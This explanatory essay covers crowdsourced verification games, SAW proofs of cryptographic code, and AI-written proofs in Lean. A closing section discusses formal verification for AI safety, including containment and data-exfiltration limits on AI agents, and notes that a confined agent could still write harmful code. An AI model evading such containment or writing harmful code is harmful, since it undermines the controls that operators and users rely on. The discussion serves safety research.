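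The saving of 41 minutes out of 45 was measured on only one program, with one developer on each side, and the times exclude the hours that players spent. A more serious problem is that the experiment compares players with an expert working by hand. The team's software could send the same constraints to an automatic solver, and the University of Washington lists the comparison between players and fully automated solvers as a question for future study. For another property of Hadoop-common, the correct use of locks, the tools inferred the annotations and completed the proof without players.

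The case for people is a little stronger in Ghost Map, the game from Raytheon BBN Technologies. Its software searches a simplified map of a program for paths that would lead to a flaw, and players try to show that the program can never follow them. The following code, adapted from an example in Raytheon BBN Technologies' *Proof by Games* (2016), takes a lock on even passes through a loop and releases it on odd ones:

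```c
int locked = 0;
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
    if (i % 2 == 0) {
        if (locked) error();
        locked = 1;
    } else {
        if (!locked) error();
        locked = 0;
    }
}
```

The program never calls `error`, because at the start of every pass `locked` equals the remainder when `i` is divided by 2. But `n` could be any size, so a checker that rules out suspicious paths one at a time can always find a longer one. BBN's team found that the default settings of CPAchecker, which the team considered the best free tool of this type, could not verify the code. Ghost Map could verify it if the player chose the right steps. However, the example is tiny, and an expert could have tried other CPAchecker settings.

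Ghost Map's players produced 2,592 pieces of proof for real but fairly small programs. BBN could not apply the system to its original targets, the Linux kernel and BIND (a program that translates internet names into addresses).

SRI's second game, Binary Fission, gave players a more limited job. Fava, Shapiro and colleagues write that players compose a precondition by separating program states that violate an assertion from those that preserve it. At each step, players choose from up to a hundred ready-made filters, and their choices form a branching tree. The tree allows preconditions of the form "either this or that", which SRI's team considered an advantage over traditional automated methods. But standard machine-learning programs also build such trees, so it is again uncertain how much human judgement contributed.

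### What the best players did

Charles River Analytics hoped to learn strategies from the most productive players that it could teach to others or automate. With Raytheon BBN Technologies, it observed two such players, who had both concentrated on Hyperspace, the sequel to Ghost Map. Charles River found no useful strategy. It concluded that the players had succeeded because they enjoyed the game and spent a lot of time on it, and that some of their habits did not help at all. A later online session with contest winners gave it the same impression. BBN, however, concluded that top players approach the game very differently from casual ones, who "simply don't stand a chance".

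Both could be right. The top players may differ from most people in understanding the game at all, and time may explain the differences among those who understand it. Two people are too few to tell. But if BBN's view is correct, it undermines the original idea of a large untrained crowd. BBN came to favour attracting many people to find the few who can do the work.

### Paying the crowd

The second round had trouble attracting even those few. In July and August 2015, Charles River ran a contest whose top prize was a web conference with the developers and DARPA. During the contest, only one person made progress in Hyperspace and two in Dynamakr, the successor to CircuitBot.

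Three teams also tried Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for money. The trial covered Dynamakr, Hyperspace and Paradox, but not Monster Proof. BBN removed everything game-like from Hyperspace and offered one cent for finishing the long tutorial and $1 for each level. Workers finished every level in less than a day, whereas weeks had sometimes passed without a proof on the public website.

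Washington's team paid ten cents per Paradox level, plus a bonus, capped at $1.25, of 25 cents for every five minutes in which a worker kept improving the score. It received 10 to 20 solutions per level within 48 hours, while the public site needed a few weeks to collect as many. Paid workers and volunteers achieved the top scores about equally often. The team found no difference in their willingness to lower their score temporarily in search of a better solution, though it had thought paid workers might be less willing.

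At these rates, 20 solutions to a level cost at most $27. The price is low partly because the bonus comes to $3 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Charles River Analytics concluded that paid crowdsourcing worked better than the games, and recommended that future projects start with payment and perhaps add a game later. Kestrel Technology's *CircuitBot* (2016), the final report of Dynamakr's developers, also recommends "paid iterations". The trials favoured the paid version because the free site had few visitors at the time, and they mostly measured how fast solutions arrived, not how many proofs they completed. But the games were meant to attract free labour, so the lack of visitors was itself a shortcoming of the games. The results also suggest that the work did not require the fantasy worlds and cartoon characters. BBN proposed offering its stripped-down interface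 to professional programmers, which is close to the more modest of Tomb's two forecasts.

Tomb and Cammarata were still optimistic in August 2015, when they wrote that game-based work on problems requiring human intuition "could be a viable industry within the next 10 years". Charles River shut down the Verigames servers at the end of that November. It left up a small site that linked to the games BBN, the University of Washington and SRI continued to host, but not to StormBound or Monster Proof.

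## Verified cryptographic code and automated proof, 2013 to 2026

Tomb's other project at Galois, the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), continued after the games ended. It relies on a few specialists instead of the kind of crowd StormBound used. SAW needs no loop invariants, but it handles only programs whose loops have a fixed limit on iterations. In 2017 Tomb, by then an R&D lead at the company, gave two talks on how SAW worked and what it had verified.

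### Comparing code with a specification

SAW checks whether two descriptions of a computation agree on every input. Its most common use, according to Galois's product page, *SAW*, is comparing a C or Java program with a specification in Cryptol, a language Galois created for describing cryptographic algorithms.

Tomb (2017), in *Assuring Crypto Code with Automated Reasoning*, a talk at the QCon London conference, included a function that swaps two bytes without using a third variable. It works like this:

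```c
void swap(uint8_t *p, uint8_t *q) {
    *p = *p ^ *q;
    *q = *p ^ *q;
    *p = *p ^ *q;
}
```

The `^` operator compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so any number combined with itself gives zero. SAW uses symbolic execution, which means running the function on letters that stand for any byte and recording the expressions that result:

| After | `*p` | `*q` |
|---|---|---|
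| Start | A | B |
| Line 1 | A ^ B | B |
| Line 2 | A ^ B | (A ^ B) ^ B |
| Line 3 | (A ^ B) ^ ((A ^ B) ^ B) | (A ^ B) ^ B |

The specification requires `*p` to end as B and `*q` as A. SAW turns this into a formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for bytes that make the final expressions differ from B and A. The solver finds none because the repeated terms cancel out, so the function is correct for all 65,536 pairs of bytes.

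Tomb's specification sets up two separate bytes, so the proof doesn't cover a caller who passes the same address for `p` and `q`. In that case, the first line sets the shared byte to zero and destroys the value.

Real programs also contain branches and loops. At a branch, SAW combines the two outcomes into one "if-then-else" expression. Tomb (2017) explained in *Type Theory in the Software Analysis Workbench* that SAW unrolls a loop, treating ten passes as ten copies of the code inside. Nobody has to find an invariant, but the number of passes must have a limit. For example, SAW could check the earlier `find` function for arrays of ten elements, but each other length would need its own proof.

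Cryptographic code suits this method well. Tomb pointed out that it is usually short, with small fixed input and output sizes and a limited running time, and that specifications already exist.

If the two sides disagree, the solver returns a counterexample. Tomb compared two functions that find the lowest 1 in a number's binary form, a simple loop and an optimised version. SAW took about 0.02 seconds to prove that they gave the same result for all 32-bit numbers. For the 64-bit versions, it took 0.03 seconds to find that they differed on the number whose only 1 is in the highest position. The loop shifted the constant `1`, which C normally stores in 32 bits, so it could not check the upper half of the number properly. With an ordinary compiler, it would return 32 instead of 64. The proof succeeded after Tomb changed the constant to 64 bits.

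### Wrong answers without a crash

A tool could find Heartbleed without a description of what OpenSSL was meant to do, because no C program should read past the end of an array. In the QCon talk, Tomb discussed another OpenSSL bug that such a tool could not find. It was in modular reduction, which replaces a large number with its remainder after division by a fixed number. The code could give the wrong remainder without breaking the rules of C, so a tool needed a description of what the code should compute. According to Tomb, the bug was discovered the day before OpenSSL 0.9.8g was released, and a fix took another six months. Many users were slow to upgrade, and a description of an exploit appeared four years later.

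Galois found a very similar bug in its own Java code for ECDSA, a method of making digital signatures. The code stores very large numbers in 32-bit pieces. In simplified form, the faulty part looked like this:

```java
d = low + of;          // may need more than 32 bits
low = (int) d;
d >>= 32;              // d now holds the carry
d = middle - of;       // should be: d += middle - of
```

Adding `of` to the lowest piece can produce a carry, just as 8 + 4 does in decimal arithmetic. The last line should add the carry to the next piece, but it overwrites that piece instead. Since `of` is always between 1 and 4, a carry occurs only when the lowest piece is within four of its maximum. If the pieces were random, the chance of a carry would be between 1 in 4.3 billion and 1 in 1.1 billion. Testing took two hours and 8 billion reductions to find the bug, while a solver called ABC took 20 seconds.

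StormBound's kind of proof would not have helped here, since a program can be free of undefined behaviour and still get its arithmetic wrong.

### The cost of expert proofs

Tomb gave these approximate figures for three SAW projects in January 2017:

| Code | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof script | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption in OpenSSL (C) | 1,300 | 230 | 5 per proof | at least 1 hour per proof |
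| ECDSA signatures from Galois (Java) | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,500 | under 5 minutes |
| HMAC in Amazon's s2n (C) | 300 | 15 | 400 | under 1 minute per proof |

HMAC computes a short code from a message and a secret key, so the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered the message. The library s2n is Amazon's counterpart to OpenSSL. Most of the scripts were what Tomb called "plumbing", such as matching a program's memory to the variables in the specification, and for HMAC the plumbing was longer than the program.

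*Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes the finished project. Tomb is one of its twelve authors, though it is not clear how they divided the work. Verifying HMAC and a random bit generator each took about three months of engineering effort. Verifying the handshake, in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection, took eight months and revealed a bug, which the developers fixed.

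Verifying 300 lines of HMAC code in three months works out to about 0.6 lines an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour work year. The seL4 team verified about 0.4 lines an hour. The comparison is rough, because the two projects proved different things and the three months included learning the algorithm and the code, but it gives no sign that experts had become much faster.

The s2n proofs held up better when the code changed. SAW re-ran them whenever a developer submitted a change, 956 times from November 2016 until the paper was written, and people had to repair them only three times. Many of those changes did not touch the verified code. Still, at least for small components with stable specifications, the result weakens the argument by Dean and colleagues that verification could never catch up with software that developers keep rewriting.

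The HMAC proof assumed that the underlying hash functions were correct, and the team checked only six message sizes, chosen to exercise every branch. Messages can be up to about 16,000 bytes long, and checking every length would have taken too long to repeat after each change.

Galois later verified two harder pieces of code in AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's general cryptographic library: AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data, and SHA-384, which computes a fixed-size fingerprint of it. Both mix C with hand-optimised machine instructions, and neither was designed for verification. Dodds (2022) reports in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* that the proofs took about nine person-months. They show that the code matches its specification and has no undefined behaviour, but only for chosen input sizes, because SAW still needs bounded loops. They don't address side channels, such as variations in running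 time that might reveal a key.

Dodds, who works at Galois, warns that systems with such proofs may still contain bugs. If a specification assumes that an input is positive and another part of the program passes a negative number, the proof guarantees nothing. Dodds also writes that a few difficult steps account for most of the cost, and that teams able to do this work are uncommon. Wider use would require teaching many more people to engineer proofs. Tomb had described much the same shortage eight years earlier.

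### Tomb's move to Amazon

Tomb's profile for the NASA Formal Methods 2023 conference also gives his affiliation as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. ICSE's profile of Tomb lists two papers at a 2024 workshop on Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against specifications written alongside it. One paper was about using several solvers, and the other was about generating tests.

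Tomb also co-wrote *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) with many colleagues at Amazon. The paper is about the AWS authorization engine, which decides whether a request is allowed and runs a billion times a second. Over four years, the team used formal verification to make sure that changes to the engine would do only what was intended and would not alter its behaviour for existing customers. This was a much larger task than verifying a few hundred lines of HMAC, and specialists again did the work.

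### Automation overtakes the crowd

Tomb's forecast covered 2019 to 2024. The closest thing to another trial of crowdsourcing began in November 2024, when the Rust Foundation and AWS launched a contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust. The library has about 34,000 functions, and the contest offers money for specific challenges. The crowd is small and skilled, with at least 21 outside contributors from four institutions, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026).

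In the first year, contributors wrote 725 harnesses for a verifier called Kani. A harness is a short piece of code that calls a function with symbolic inputs, so that Kani can check all their possible values. Growth levelled off around October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. The Kani team at AWS then built Autoharness, which writes harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified 11,970 of them.

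As with StormBound's assertions, the total overstates the result. Only 989 functions, including manual work, have proofs against full contracts, which state what must be true when a function is called and when it returns. People probably supplied most of these stronger results, since 694 of the hand-written harnesses came with contracts. Some functions marked unsafe in Rust passed without any stated precondition, which the Rust Foundation considers a useful signal but not a complete safety proof. Autoharness also had to skip more than 9,600 generic functions, which work with many types of data.

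Autoharness saves people from writing routine code, but it does not work out what a function is supposed to do. Language models can attempt that too. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a C compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and an interactive theorem prover. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. The theorem can be written as:

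decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem holds at every compression level, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). That is much broader than a proof for six message sizes, but it applies to the Lean version, not to the C library already in use. A program that left data unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so users still need the tests or further theorems for assurance that the program compresses data and uses the right format.

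*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) used AI agents to study existing code, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases. The count means little by itself, since an agent can prove any number of trivial theorems, but the work also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. AI systems have also proved open theorems in mathematics. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists, among results formalised in Lean, a new bound, obtained autonomously by an AI, on a long-standing problem about the zeta function.

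In January 2017, Tomb called Lean "a prime candidate" for integration with SAW. He had expected theorem provers to become more useful through a better interface for people, but in the zlib and Lean Squad projects, AI found the proofs. That removes much of the labour that StormBound was meant to spread across a crowd, though someone still has to judge whether the theorems express the intended properties.

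### Verification and the reliability of AI

Formal verification has become more attractive to people concerned with AI safety because proofs now take less work. Much of their case is about the ordinary software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that verification could ensure that an AI agent operates only within approved systems, or that limits on sending data outside always hold. It accepts that verification cannot eliminate every risk, but argues that securing just the parts people can define formally would still leave an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit.

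One such effort is Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Its researchers want machine-checked guarantees for the software that runs language models and returns their answers. A flaw in that software could expose one customer's data to another when both use the same processor. The project is funded by ARIA, a British research funding agency, which wrote in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". As with StormBound's players, the reasoning is that a proof checker can reject a bad proof wherever it came from. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* similarly proposes formally verified communication protocols to help protect trained models from theft by hostile states.

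Proving that a model itself will behave safely is much harder. Even if verified software confines an agent to one folder, the agent can still write harmful code there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists proofs about AI-written code and containment measures as research directions, but says current methods for quantifying safety are not common or practical for frontier AI systems.

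Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, raised three objections to relying on verification for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, and was speaking in a personal capacity.

- **Models are too large.** Even a small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would make the proof irrelevant to the real system.
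- **The world is hard to specify.** A proof that an AI is safe needs a mathematical model of the world, and someone must then show that this model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds's example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has.
- **Verified tools are not a substitute for safe AI.** Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. People could also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

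Omohundro answered similar doubts in a comment on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Some critics cite Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine whether every program will finish. Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify all software, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which has proved a good forecast.

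The reply is convincing for access controls and the software that runs models. Dodds's experience supports it, since Galois found existing systems much harder to verify than systems built to be verified. The reply is less convincing as an answer to Hatfield-Dodds's first two objections. A model's parameters come from training, so engineers cannot structure them for easy proof as they would a program, and a better theorem prover cannot supply the missing biological knowledge needed to define which DNA is safe.
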